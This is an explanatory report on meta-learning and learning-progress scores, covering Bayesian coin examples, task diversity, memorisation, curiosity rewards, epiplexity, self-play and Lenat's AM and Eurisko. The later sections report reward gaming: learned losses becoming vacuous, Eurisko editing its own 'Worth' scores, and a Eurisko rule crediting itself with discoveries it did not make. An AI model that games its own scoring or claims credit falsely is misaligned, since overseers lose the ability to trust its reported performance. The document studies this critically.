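The mint in the earlier example makes coins that land heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Let d be the number of heads minus the number of tails so far. For a learner that knows the mint, the odds that a coin is the heads-heavy kind are 9 to the power d, and its prediction of heads is

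$$p=\frac{0.9\times 9^{d}+0.1}{9^{d}+1}$$

When the coin is fair, this learner predicts 0.5 only if heads and tails are level, and the chance of that is 8 per cent after 100 flips and 0.8 per cent after 10,000. On a fair coin d wanders at random, and after 100 flips it is typically about 8 away from zero, where the learner's odds are 43 million to one in favour of one kind of coin. Because d never stops wandering, the learner keeps becoming almost certain of one kind of coin and then of the other, however much data it gets.

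Most of the time it gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, while each happens half the time. Using logarithms to base 2, its average loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.9-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.1\approx 1.74\ \text{bits per flip}$$

A learner that converges on 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per flip, which equals the 0.69 nats in the earlier example. The mint learner would do better if it ignored the coin altogether.

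The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only moves probability between hypotheses that had some to begin with. When none of the candidate models is true, Li and Yang define the best choice as the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, that divergence is the number of extra bits per flip a learner needs when it uses the wrong coin's probabilities. The fair coin is 0.74 bits from both kinds of mint coin, so neither is a better choice than the other. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is closer to the heads-heavy kind, so the learner would settle on a 0.9 probability of heads and stay there.

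Reserving just 1 per cent of the prior for an extra hypothesis fixes this. The extra hypothesis can be a fair coin or a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The table gives each learner's total loss in bits over 100 flips, which doesn't depend on the order of the flips.

| Learner's prior | 90 heads | 70 heads | 50 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two mint coins only | 47.9 | 111.3 | 173.7 |
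| 99% mint coins, 1% fair coin | 47.9 | 106.6 | 106.6 |
| 99% mint coins, 1% unknown bias | 47.9 | 97.9 | 109.7 |
| Unknown bias only | 50.6 | 91.3 | 103.0 |

On the mint's coins, the 1 per cent reserve adds at most 0.014 bits of loss over the whole sequence. After one head, adding the fair coin lowers the predicted probability of a second head from 0.820 to 0.817. On other coins, the learner's loss is at most 6.6 bits higher than if it had started with the right extra hypothesis. An engineer could get the same effect in a trained network by making one training coin in a hundred fair, because Ortega and colleagues derived the same 6.6-bit limit for a task that makes up 1 per cent of training.

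This remedy covers only the possibilities someone thought to include. A coin that alternated between heads and tails would land heads 50 times in 100 flips, so every learner in the table would lose at least 100 bits on it, although the pattern is obvious. To predict it, a learner would have to give alternation a share of the prior, and a hundred such additions at 1 per cent each would leave nothing for the mint. If the prior were spread evenly over all sequences, the learner would learn nothing, as in Wolpert's average.

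### Memorising tasks or learning to learn

A neural network has no written prior, but its training tasks play a similar role. The network might treat them as a complete list of what can happen, or it might learn a method that also works on tasks missing from the list. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which happens as the list grows.

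Their tasks were linear regressions with eight inputs and noisy outputs. Each task had its own vector of coefficients, w, and a transformer had to predict outputs from up to 16 examples in its input. The researchers drew a fixed set of coefficient vectors for training and then tested the network on entirely new ones. They compared it with two ideal predictors. One assumes that only the training tasks exist, and estimates w as a weighted average of their coefficients:

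$$\hat{w}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

E is the sum of squared errors on the examples when task i's coefficients are used to predict them, and σ² is the noise variance. The other predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that pulls its estimates slightly towards zero. It is the best possible predictor when the coefficients can take any value and follow a bell curve.

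An example with a single coefficient, w, shows the difference. Suppose the two training tasks have w = 1 and w = 3, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. If a new task produces an output of 2.2 for an input of 1, the finite-list predictor estimates w as 2.66 and ridge regression estimates it as 1.76. After ten such examples with an average output of 2.2, the finite-list predictor gives 3.00 and ridge regression gives 2.15. Like the mint learner with the fair coin, the finite-list predictor becomes certain of a value on its list when the right value lies between the two listed.

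With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the finite-list predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks brought it closer to the finite-list predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when the number was above it.

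This result is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account of meta-training. Even with 32,768 tasks, the finite-list predictor has the lowest possible training loss, because the training data contain only those tasks. The networks that could solve new tasks had therefore not fully minimised their training loss. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning.

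Better optimisation can then worsen the results. In smaller networks trained on up to about 1,000 tasks, the match with ridge regression improved at first and then declined as training continued. The best stopping point came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. Deeper or wider networks needed more tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, considerably reduced the number needed.

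In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues had found a similar transition with images. They made new tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling the ten labels. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

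With few training tasks, the network memorised them all and did not improve as it saw more images. With more tasks, it used the first images to work out which training task it faced, and improved only on those tasks. It needed at least 8,192 training tasks before it also improved on new ones, including tasks made from pictures of clothing. This figure and the threshold in the regression experiments come from different problems and different networks, so neither is a general rule for how many tasks are enough.

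After 99 labelled examples, the trained transformer correctly labelled 73.7 per cent of new digits, 62.2 per cent of clothing pictures and 19.4 per cent of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs on which guessing would score 10 per cent. Ordinary gradient descent scored 70.3, 50.8 and 14.8 per cent. The learned method is fairly general, but it is weak on photographs. It could not learn from scrambled pixels that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. When Kirsch and colleagues gave it features from a network already trained on ImageNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45 per cent.

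Adding tasks also makes meta-training harder. The loss often stayed almost flat for a long time before dropping sharply, about 35,000 steps in one run, and these plateaus grew longer with the number of tasks. Larger batches shortened them, as did giving a fraction of each batch the same label order, which makes part of the problem easy to memorise. Some early memorising may therefore help a network reach a general method later. The network also needs a large enough memory. Across several designs, the amount of information a network could carry from one example to the next predicted its performance better than its number of weights.

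Later work has tried to explain the transition. In 2024 Yue Lu and colleagues mathematically derived one for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which memorises when training tasks are few and generalises to new tasks when they are many. In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues proposed that networks trade off lower loss against a simpler solution. Memorising tens of thousands of tasks takes a complicated solution, whereas ridge regression is the same short procedure for any number of tasks. That would explain why weight decay helps and extra capacity hurts. Both groups studied small networks on artificial problems.

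The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. All of the regression tasks came from one bell curve and had the same form, so a network past the threshold has learned only linear regression.

### Scoring well without using the support set

A learner can do well on its training tasks, and even on new examples from them, without learning to learn. If the mint stamped a serial number on every coin and the network could read it, enough flips of each training coin would let the network memorise which numbers belong to heads-heavy coins. Its average loss would then be 0.47 bits per flip, compared with 0.68 for a learner that predicts from knowledge of the mint and one flip. The support flip adds no information once the serial number identifies the kind of coin. The outer loop therefore favours the memorising network, even though that network could not interpret a number it had never seen.

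Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) named this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. It arises when the query alone identifies the training task. They define memorisation as complete when the support set does not affect the prediction once the query and the trained weights are fixed.

Their main example was judging how far an object on a table had rotated from its standard position. Each object was a task, and its support set contained pictures labelled with the correct angles, from which a learner could work out the standard position. But there were only 50 training objects, so a network could instead recognise each one and recall its standard position. Recall fails for a new object, because its standard position is arbitrary and can only be worked out from the support set.

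On 15 new objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39. A conditional neural process, a network that summarised the support set in a vector, had an error of 8.48. Depending partly on chance, some training runs memorised and others adapted. The memorising solutions had the lower training error, so choosing the run with the best training score would have selected a run that memorised instead of one that adapted.

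In image classification, researchers usually avoid the problem by shuffling the labels between tasks, so that the query alone never reveals the right label. When Yin and colleagues instead gave every class a permanent label, MAML's accuracy was only 7.8 per cent on tasks with 20 handwritten characters and one example of each. Guessing would score 5 per cent.

Shuffling is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions. Each patient is a task, and the patient's earlier responses to drugs are the support set. Randomly assigning drugs to symptoms would destroy the relationship the system has to learn. But if the system can recognise its training patients from their symptoms, it may ignore the drug histories and then do no better for new patients than an ordinary model trained on everyone's data.

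Their remedy limits how much the weights can store. Memorising 50 standard positions takes more information than a general method for reading the position from the support set. They therefore added random noise to the weights and trained the system to minimise

$$\text{average query loss}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\varphi)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here q is the distribution of the noisy weights. The second term measures how far q diverges from standard bell curves, which contain no information about the tasks, and β sets the strength of this penalty. In MAML, the penalty applies only to weights that the inner loop does not update, so the network can still learn as much as it needs from the support set.

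The penalty reduced the errors on new objects from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML and from 8.48 to 2.89 for the conditional neural process. On the characters with permanent labels, it raised MAML's accuracy from 7.8 to 83.3 per cent. Ordinary weight decay on all the weights reduced the conditional neural process's error only to 6.86, probably because it also restricts the parts that process the support set. The network memorises if the penalty's strength, β, is too small, and can't store what the tasks have in common if β is too large.

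Limiting how much information passes from the query through the network was less reliable. Yin and colleagues suspect the network could compute the angle first and then pass on only the answer, which takes very little information.

### Giving the learner someone else's examples

One way to detect a learner that ignores its support set is to give each task another task's support set while keeping the queries and correct answers the same. If the average score hardly changes, either the learner isn't using what is specific to each support set or the test is too small to detect the difference.

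For the learner that has seen one flip of a mint coin, the swap raises the average loss from 0.68 to 1.38 bits, because a flip of one coin doesn't help predict flips of another. The loss of the network that reads serial numbers stays at 0.47 bits on the training coins.

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, September 2026) applied this test to a language model that adapts to individual users. Each user was a task. The support set was the user's history of labelled items, and the query was a new item, either a news article to put in one of 15 categories or a product review to rate from 1 to 5. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its weights stayed fixed. It wrote a short profile of the user from the history, then used the profile to answer.

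The meta-parameter φ in this system was a written instruction, the same for all users, for turning a history into a profile. In the outer loop, the model read about the errors a version of the instruction had caused and rewrote that version. Versions were compared by their scores on a separate group of users. The best one did not beat the original handwritten instruction. On 200 new users, it got 76.5 per cent of the news categories right, compared with 77.5 per cent for the original, and its average rating error was 0.425, compared with 0.400. Neither difference was statistically significant.

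To find out why, Byrne and colleagues recomputed the score that guided the search for 30 validation users, with either their own histories or someone else's. On news categories, the score was 0.833 with the right histories and 0.800 with the wrong ones (p = 0.555). On ratings, also scaled so that higher is better, it was 0.896 and 0.883 (p = 0.622). They also ran the search with mismatched histories, and the resulting instruction did about as well on new users as the one trained with the right histories. They conclude that the score could not distinguish real adaptation from its absence, so the search could only improve the instruction's general wording.

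That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The recomputed scores used only two queries per user, so the difference on news categories was just two answers out of 60. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of nearly 12, so a useful effect is still possible. Results from the 200 test users also suggest that using the right user's history matters. With a handwritten instruction, profiles from a user's own history gave 74.5 per cent accuracy on news categories, and profiles from a random other user's history gave 66.5 per cent. The average rating errors were 0.450 and 0.565 respectively.

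There is better evidence that evolving the instruction failed to improve on the original, at least for this model and these two problems. The histories did contain information that the profiles lost. When the model received 20 relevant items from the user's history instead of a profile, its rating error fell to 0.250, compared with 0.425 for the evolved instruction.

A mismatch test therefore needs enough queries to detect the smallest effect that would matter. For 27 of the 200 test users, the instructions trained on real histories and those trained on mismatched histories differed in whether they got the news category right. If swapping histories changed answers at about that rate, the test would need roughly 950 independent queries to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.3 points.

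A drop in the score after the swap shows that the learner uses the support set, but not that it can learn something new. A network that only works out which training task it faces would show the same drop on those tasks. To test for new learning, the experimenter has to use tasks that were not in the training set, run the same swap, and check that the score with the right examples improves as more of them are given.

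## Measuring whether a pattern is worth finding

People chose the training tasks for nearly all of the systems described so far. A system that chooses its own tasks needs to score how useful a pattern will be before it has found a use for it. Most proposed scores are based on the learner's own prediction errors, because these are available at every step and need no labels. Some scores reward low errors, some reward high errors, and some reward falling errors.

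### A constant, a tape and a coin

Suppose a learner can watch any of three sources that produce heads or tails. The constant always produces heads. The tape endlessly repeats a recording of 100 coin flips. The coin is fair and produces a new random flip each time. The loss is again measured in bits.

The learner can already predict the constant. It cannot predict the tape on the first pass, so it loses 1 bit per symbol. Suppose this loss halves with every repeat. On the fair coin, it always loses 1 bit per flip. The table gives average losses over blocks of 100 symbols.

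| Source | Loss in block 2 | Fall since block 1 | Loss in block 11 | Fall since block 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A learner rewarded for low loss will choose the constant, where it has nothing left to learn, and one rewarded for high loss will choose the coin, where it can never learn anything. A learner rewarded for reducing its loss will choose the tape, and the reward will shrink as it learns the tape, so it can move on. However, the tape and the coin look identical during the first block, so the learner has to spend time on both before any measure of progress can distinguish them.

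### Prediction error and the noisy television

Schmidhuber dates his work on artificial curiosity to 1990. In his early design, one network predicted the results of an agent's actions, while a second network chose the actions and earned a reward when the predictions were wrong. This encourages the agent to try things it cannot yet predict. In an orderly world, the errors shrink as the first network learns and the agent moves on, but random events keep producing errors however long the agent watches.

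In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a television in a simulated maze. The agent could change the channel, which brought up a random new picture. Each change produced a large prediction error, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors could reliably earn reward by changing the channel. These agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly than they did without the television.

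One defence is to ignore whatever the agent's actions do not affect. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a network to infer each action from what the agent saw before and after it, and measured prediction errors only on the features this network used. The agent would then get no reward for watching leaves move in the wind. This defence fails when the agent can change a television's channel with a remote control, because a new picture shows that the agent pressed the button. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes exploration around such distractions as an open problem. It proposes a reward for learning progress, since watching something unlearnable does not improve the agent's predictions.

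### Compression progress and learning progress

Schmidhuber had proposed a similar solution in 2008, which he called compression progress. A pattern lets an agent store its observations in fewer bits, so the agent earns a reward for each bit it saves by learning. Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, and let $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ be its compression programs before and after it learns. If C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store both p and h with the help of p, the reward is

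$$r_{t+1}=C(p_t,h)-C(p_{t+1},h)$$

Suppose the agent has heard the tape twice. It needs 200 bits to store what it heard until it notices the repeat. It then needs only 100 bits for the pattern and perhaps 10 for an instruction to play it twice, so it earns 90. Two hundred flips of the fair coin always take 200 bits, so they earn nothing. Memorising them would not help, because the program would have to contain all 200 flips. The agent also gains nothing by forgetting the tape and learning it again, because forgetting loses the same 90 bits.

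No program can find the shortest description of every history, and recompressing the whole history after every change would be slow. Practical methods therefore track recent falls in prediction error. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a 2007 agent by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues that looked for situations where it expected its squared error to decrease. Gershman considers noise the main difficulty, because errors in raw sensory predictions vary so much.

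The coin shows how noise can hide progress. A learner that mistakenly predicts heads with probability 0.6 loses 0.74 bits when the coin lands heads and 1.32 when it lands tails. Its average loss over a block of 100 flips typically changes by about 0.04 bits from one block to the next, just by chance. From the sixth pass onwards, the true progress on the tape is smaller than that. Averaging over longer blocks reduces the noise, but the learner then takes longer to notice that it has stopped improving.

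Progress also depends on the current learner. A learner that only counted heads and tails would make no progress on the tape. A more capable learner may make no progress on algebra until it has learned arithmetic, so a score based on immediate progress would steer it away from algebra.

A more basic weakness is that progress may not be useful. The tape records meaningless flips, and memorising it helps with nothing else. A learner given an endless supply of such tapes would keep being rewarded for memorising them. It would learn from the first few that tapes repeat, but nothing else it memorised would help with the next tape.

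### How much structure a learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure for whole data sets. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from the data. Consider all programs P that can give probabilities for the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the total description length:

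$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. For that program, the second term measures what still looks random.

The constant has a very short program and no randomness. The coin's program is also short, since it always predicts one half, but each flip adds 1 bit of randomness. However long the tape plays, its epiplexity is at most a little over 100 bits, which is enough for the pattern and an instruction to repeat it.

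The time limit matters because some patterns take too long to find. A secure pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that this output has almost no epiplexity for a learner with realistic computing time, even though a short program produces it.

Finzi and colleagues can't search all programs, so they estimate epiplexity from training. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The loss on the tape is 100 bits on the first pass, 50 on the second, 25 on the third and so on, which adds up to 200 bits, almost twice the limit in the definition. The estimate also tends to be high on real data, where they found it was typically several times larger than one from a more rigorous method. The two methods still usually ranked similar data sets in much the same order.

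One of their experiments resembles the three-source example. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that repeatedly updates according to a rule about neighbouring cells. Language models were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. With rule 15, the loss quickly reached its minimum. With rule 30, the loss did not fall, and the output was effectively random for the model. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally simple to write down, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a learner can extract from its output.

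High epiplexity sometimes accompanies better performance on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, presumably because the model had to work out how the position could have arisen. After fine-tuning, models trained on it were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

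Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and does not guarantee that the structure is relevant to a particular task. Epiplexity can also fall when the learner gets more computing power. In another test with rule 54, models first learned increasingly complicated shortcuts. Beyond a certain amount of computation, simulating the automaton step by step worked better. The program for this is much shorter, so the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly.

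### Rewarding a generator for the learner's progress

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned the measure into a reward. One language model generates text and another, the learner, trains on it. Both start as copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The generator's reward is

$$r_t=\sum_{x\in B}\Big(\log\frac{1}{P_{t-1}(x)}-\log\frac{1}{P_t(x)}\Big)$$

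B contains all the text generated so far, and $P_{t-1}$ and $P_t$ are the learner before and after it trains on the latest batch. This measure is Schmidhuber's compression progress without counting the bits needed to store the compressor. Memorising noise could therefore count as some progress for a large network, though memorising one batch has little effect on a loss measured over all of B.

Su and colleagues compared this with two other rewards and with a generator that did not train. Perplexity in the table measures how hard text is to predict, so lower values mean more predictable text. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that had already appeared in the same sample. GLUE is a set of language tests given to the learner after fine-tuning.

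| Generator's reward | Perplexity of its text | Repetition | Learner's perplexity on web text | Learner's GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 63.1 | 0.016 | 26.6 | 76.0 |
| Low perplexity | 5.8 | 0.468 | 32.9 | 75.9 |
| Current batch only | 169.7 | 0.002 | 29.0 | 76.3 |
| Progress on all generated text | 58.2 | 0.007 | 27.4 | 76.7 |

The reward for low perplexity produced highly repetitive text, much like the constant. The reward based on the current batch drifted towards noise, probably because a surprising batch leaves the most room for improvement on that batch. The reward for progress on all the text avoided both failures. For comparison, real web text had a perplexity of 25.4 and a repetition rate of 0.034.

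The reward for progress clearly affected the kind of text the generator wrote, but there is little evidence that it made the text more useful to the learner. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 24.7 on web text before this training. All four generators raised it, and the frozen one raised it the least. All four also raised the GLUE score from 73.9, and even the repetitive text added 2 points. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between generators are small compared with the variation between runs.

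They also used epiplexity to choose among existing sources of text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tests when trained on the selected mixture, compared with 42.8 per cent for the best earlier selection method and 42.2 per cent without selection. With a model a tenth the size, the new method led the earlier one by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Learning from programs that another model writes

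In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained both models from random weights, without any natural data. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can, in principle, express any computation. A simulated machine runs each program and outputs a string of bytes, and the learner is trained to predict the next byte. Every string of instructions is a valid program, so the generator can't make a syntax error.

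Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found difficult. They rejected this because a program can make any sequence harder by inserting random bytes, which is the noisy television again. Their final reward measures whether a sequence would push the learner's weights further along the path they have recently followed:

$$r=\Big|\big\langle\nabla L(y;\theta_e),\;P\odot(\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\Big|$$

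L is the learner's loss on the program's output y, θ_e is the learner's current weights, and θ_{e/2} is its weights halfway through the training so far. P rescales the change in each weight as the learner's optimiser does, and the angle brackets denote a dot product.

Suppose the learner has two weights. Since the halfway point, the first has risen by 1 and the second has not changed. Ignoring P, the change in brackets is (−1, 0). A sequence whose loss would fall if the first weight rose further might have a gradient of (−0.3, 0), which scores 0.3. A sequence the learner has mastered has a gradient near zero and scores almost nothing. Random bytes might have a gradient of (0, 0.5), which is large but scores nothing because the learner has made no lasting change in that direction.

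The reward uses an absolute value, so a gradient of (0.3, 0) also gives a reward of 0.3, even though the learner's recent changes have made it worse at that sequence. When Cowsik and colleagues removed the absolute value, predictions improved on web text and program code but got slightly worse on most other data.

They tested several rewards with million-parameter models. The table gives the learner's loss, in bits per byte, on natural data it had never seen. Guessing all bytes with equal probability would give a loss of 8.

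| Generator's reward | Web text | Melodies | Small photographs | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recent learning | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 | 2.29 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 | 2.50 |
| Fall in loss after one update | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 | 3.57 |
| No generator, random programs only | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 | 3.02 |

Measuring learning progress directly, as the fall in loss after an update, worked badly. On DNA, it did worse than using no generator. Some training runs failed outright, which lowered the combined results, but even the best run scored only 7.0 on web text. Averaging over half of the learner's history seems to give a much steadier signal.

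Shuffling the rewards removes any connection between a program and its reward, yet the shuffled version kept about three quarters of the improvement over random programs on web text and just over a third on photographs. Other parts of the method, such as replaying and mutating earlier programs, may therefore account for much of the benefit. The reward also helped on all the natural data in the table.

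The loss on natural data kept falling along smooth curves as model size and compute increased. The learner also acquired some in-context learning. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse strings and look up pairs in a list almost perfectly. The generator found programs for Fibonacci and geometric sequences within 512 rounds, while a search of 164 million random programs found neither. For text and code, however, training on sentences from randomly generated grammars worked better, because those grammars have a nested structure like that of language.

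Self-play also reduced the natural data needed for later training. A model that started from the self-play weights needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings to finish training, compared with 496 million from random weights. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These comparisons leave out the computation used for self-play, and the difference in final loss was small.

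In Su and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the method brought no gain when both models started from random weights. The programming language probably supplied some of the structure, because even a short random program can produce a regular sequence, while a random language model produces noise. Neither method can supply facts, as Tel Aviv University said when it announced Cowsik and colleagues' results, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not hold for commercial language models, which are much larger.

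### Tying the score to an outside measure

A system that can change how it is scored can raise its score more easily by loosening the scoring than by learning. Gershman points out that a learned loss can become vacuous, for example by giving every output the maximum reward. Researchers usually prevent this by having the outer loop optimise a separate, objective measure of performance. The same danger arises when a program can edit its own ratings. Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules, could edit its "Worth" scores in this way.

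DiscoRL shows why an outside measure matters. Its meta-network sets targets that its agents learn to match, and its outer loop optimises the reward those agents earn in their games, which the meta-network can't redefine. If the outer loop rewarded a close match instead, the meta-network could return whatever the agent had already produced, and every agent would have zero loss without learning anything.

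Gershman wants agents to choose their own goals, using a score that would be hard to cheat. He proposes expected prediction error, the amount by which the true value of pursuing a goal exceeds the agent's current estimate. A goal worth 0.8 that the agent values at 0.3 scores 0.5, and it scores 0 once the estimate is correct. An agent couldn't raise its score by declaring every goal valuable, because that would raise both numbers and leave no difference between them. The score doesn't require goals to be useful, and Gershman's own examples of goals that people choose and then pursue efficiently include a record for visiting 46,495 pubs. The proposal is also not yet a practical algorithm.

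The alternative is to score data by how much they help with a later task. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program that generates artificial training data. It scores each version by pretraining a network on the program's output, then fine-tuning the network on the real task. An endless library of random tapes would score well only if pretraining on it improved the result on that task.

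Each score then requires a training run. To save computation, Gu and colleagues keep one network for the whole search and continue its pretraining whenever they accept a new program. Their method reached a lower perplexity than FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two earlier program-search methods, with the same number of evaluations and less computation. But a program's score may then depend on what the network learned from earlier programs, just as progress scores depend on the current learner.

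Tying the score to one task could also make the system miss patterns that would help with others. But Gu and colleagues found that a generator optimised for one domain transferred to data sets in others, so the result isn't necessarily narrow. An open-ended score doesn't require choosing a task, but it can't distinguish a meaningless tape from a useful pattern.

Even the open-ended studies rely partly on outside measures. Cowsik and colleagues chose their reward after trying several at small scale, and tuned settings such as the learning rate by the loss on web text and DNA, although no natural data changed the learner's weights. An engineer could similarly combine both kinds of score, using a measure of progress that takes little compute to choose what to study and occasional tests on later tasks to check that those choices are useful. The tests would have to include tasks that weren't used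 to choose the reward or its settings.

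## Programs that rewrite their own search, and how they game their scores

A program can also try to improve its own search procedure. The meta-parameters φ are then program code, such as rules for what to try next, and the outer loop edits that code and keeps the versions that score well. This allows much larger changes than adjusting a few weights, but it can also let the program manipulate its own score. The classic example is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University around 1980. It won a national tournament twice, and one of its rules reached nearly the highest possible score by assigning itself credit for discoveries it had not made.

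### AM and its falling hit rate

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, Lenat's doctoral project. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept. Another was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples.

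AM made new concepts by editing short programs in the language Lisp. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that tests whether two sets are equal. It takes an element of the first set, checks that the second set contains it, removes it from both, and repeats until the sets are empty. AM dropped the check, so the program just removed one element from each set at every step. The new program tests whether both sets run out together, which means they are the same size, and this led AM to the idea of number. Another heuristic was to study extreme results of a function. AM applied it to divisors and picked out the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes.

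After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat concluded that his heuristics suited sets but not the number theory AM had reached. He added some new heuristics, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

Lenat's later explanation, in *EURISKO* (1983), gives more weight to the programming language. He argues that many mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small edit to one often produced another. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edit rarely produced anything useful. If so, much of AM's inductive bias came from Lisp, and AM could not renew it. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), also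 emphasise the role of representation.

The small effect of the extra heuristics fits this explanation, but nobody tested it properly. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, criticised the program's techniques as obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, wrote that nobody had yet established exactly why AM succeeded and eventually failed.

### Rules that change rules

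Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so they could modify one another. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, a condition and an action, sometimes more than a page long. Lenat gradually divided these blocks into many small fields, which reduced the average length of the code in a field from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce useful heuristics. So Eurisko could improve its heuristics only after Lenat had redesigned the language for writing them, though it later added some new kinds of field itself.

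For example, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so Eurisko followed another heuristic and generalised it by replacing an "and" in its conditions with "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which it kept permanently, prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

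### The Traveller tournaments

Lenat tested Eurisko on Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no one could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computing time.

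Most players entered about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left the opponent with one ship and Eurisko with 46. The fleet won the national tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast, unarmoured ships. Johnson reports that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time.

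Many of the winning designs exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Lenat explains that Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The 1981 fleet also had a tiny ship that almost no weapon could hit. If a battle went badly, this ship could hold the front alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then in effect start again. The 1982 rules banned repairs but created other loopholes. In one, which Lenat describes in his companion paper, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

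### How much Eurisko contributed

Lenat was part of what this report calls the outer loop. He reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone.

The 60 per cent figure is only Lenat's impression. He reports neither a run without his interventions nor a test of how well he could have done with the battle simulator alone. He credits Eurisko with all the innovative designs, but says he sometimes had to recognise their importance himself. The companion paper describes fighters that travelled into battle without a carrier, a powerful tactic that Eurisko found more or less by accident and did not identify as significant.

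There is less reason to doubt the victories themselves. Lenat cites a tournament report in a magazine for Traveller players, which lists the whole 1981 fleet, but the account of how Eurisko found its designs comes from him. Eurisko's results in mathematics were more modest. In about 500 hours, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

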